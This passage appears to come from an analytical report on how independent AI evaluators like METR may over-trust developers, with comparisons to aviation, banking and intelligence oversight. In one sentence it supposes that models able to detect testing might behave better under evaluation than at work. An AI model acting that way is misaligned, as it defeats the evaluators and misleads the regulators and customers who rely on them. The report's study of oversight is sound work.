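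OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's, so a tester might misread a harmless behavior or overlook a serious one. The two companies also train similar kinds of models and worry about similar dangers. If both had missed the same risk, their matching results would have wrongly suggested that it was absent. Since they tested public models through ordinary channels, they learned nothing from the exchange about unreleased models or what happened during training, which are the embedded evaluators' main concerns.

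### Applying the three tests

No major case of over-trust by an AI evaluator has been documented. In May, METR had independent evidence that supported Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic's own argument didn't change METR's decision. In November, METR had little contrary data to challenge Anthropic's index with, so one can say only that METR depended on the developer.

There is one small documented case, in which the partner was an AI agent. One of the AI agents analysing data for an early draft of the August report by Wijk and colleagues missed a large part of the data, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. The case meets all three tests because they held the full data, the agent's mistake affected their draft, and METR's earlier work had shown that such agents have poor judgement. The investigators corrected the mistake before publication and disclosed it, but they expect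 that an unknown number of other errors remain.

The conditions that make over-trust likely are much better documented than over-trust itself. Developers choose their evaluators, produce most of the data, and can often decide who talks to whom. Evaluators hope to be invited back. Very few organisations have enough skill and access to check each other. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect what the public believes about two of the leading companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google and Meta.

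### What differs from aviation, banking and intelligence

Embedded evaluators can't stop a developer from releasing a model. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX and bank supervisors can close a bank, but METR has no such power over Anthropic. The developer makes the final decision about its own product. If an evaluator over-trusts the developer, the harm comes mostly through readers, such as governments, customers and investors, who become less cautious because someone independent has looked. One reader who commented on an online copy of the August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted access and editorial independence like that of American air crash investigators. Those investigators have legal powers that METR lacks, although they too rely on manufacturers for technical help.

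AI evaluators have an advantage over intelligence analysts because they can repeat a test. Nobody could rerun October 1973 with a less confident ally, but an evaluator can give the same model the same task a thousand times and change one detail. This should make independent data much easier to collect. The advantage shrinks if models can tell when someone is testing them, since a model, unlike an aircraft's control software, might then behave better in a test than at work.

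Evaluators also have to work quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. After a year, an AI company may have replaced the model that was evaluated, while a bank examiner returning after the same interval will find many of the same loans.

They also have fewer outcomes to learn from. Behn and colleagues could check German banks' estimates against actual defaults, but there is no such record for a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can still check smaller predictions, such as whether a safeguard will survive a month of attacks or how well the next model will do on a particular test. If they and the developer wrote down separate forecasts before seeing the results, after a few dozen forecasts both would know how often the developer was right when they disagreed,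 which officials in Washington never knew about their ally.
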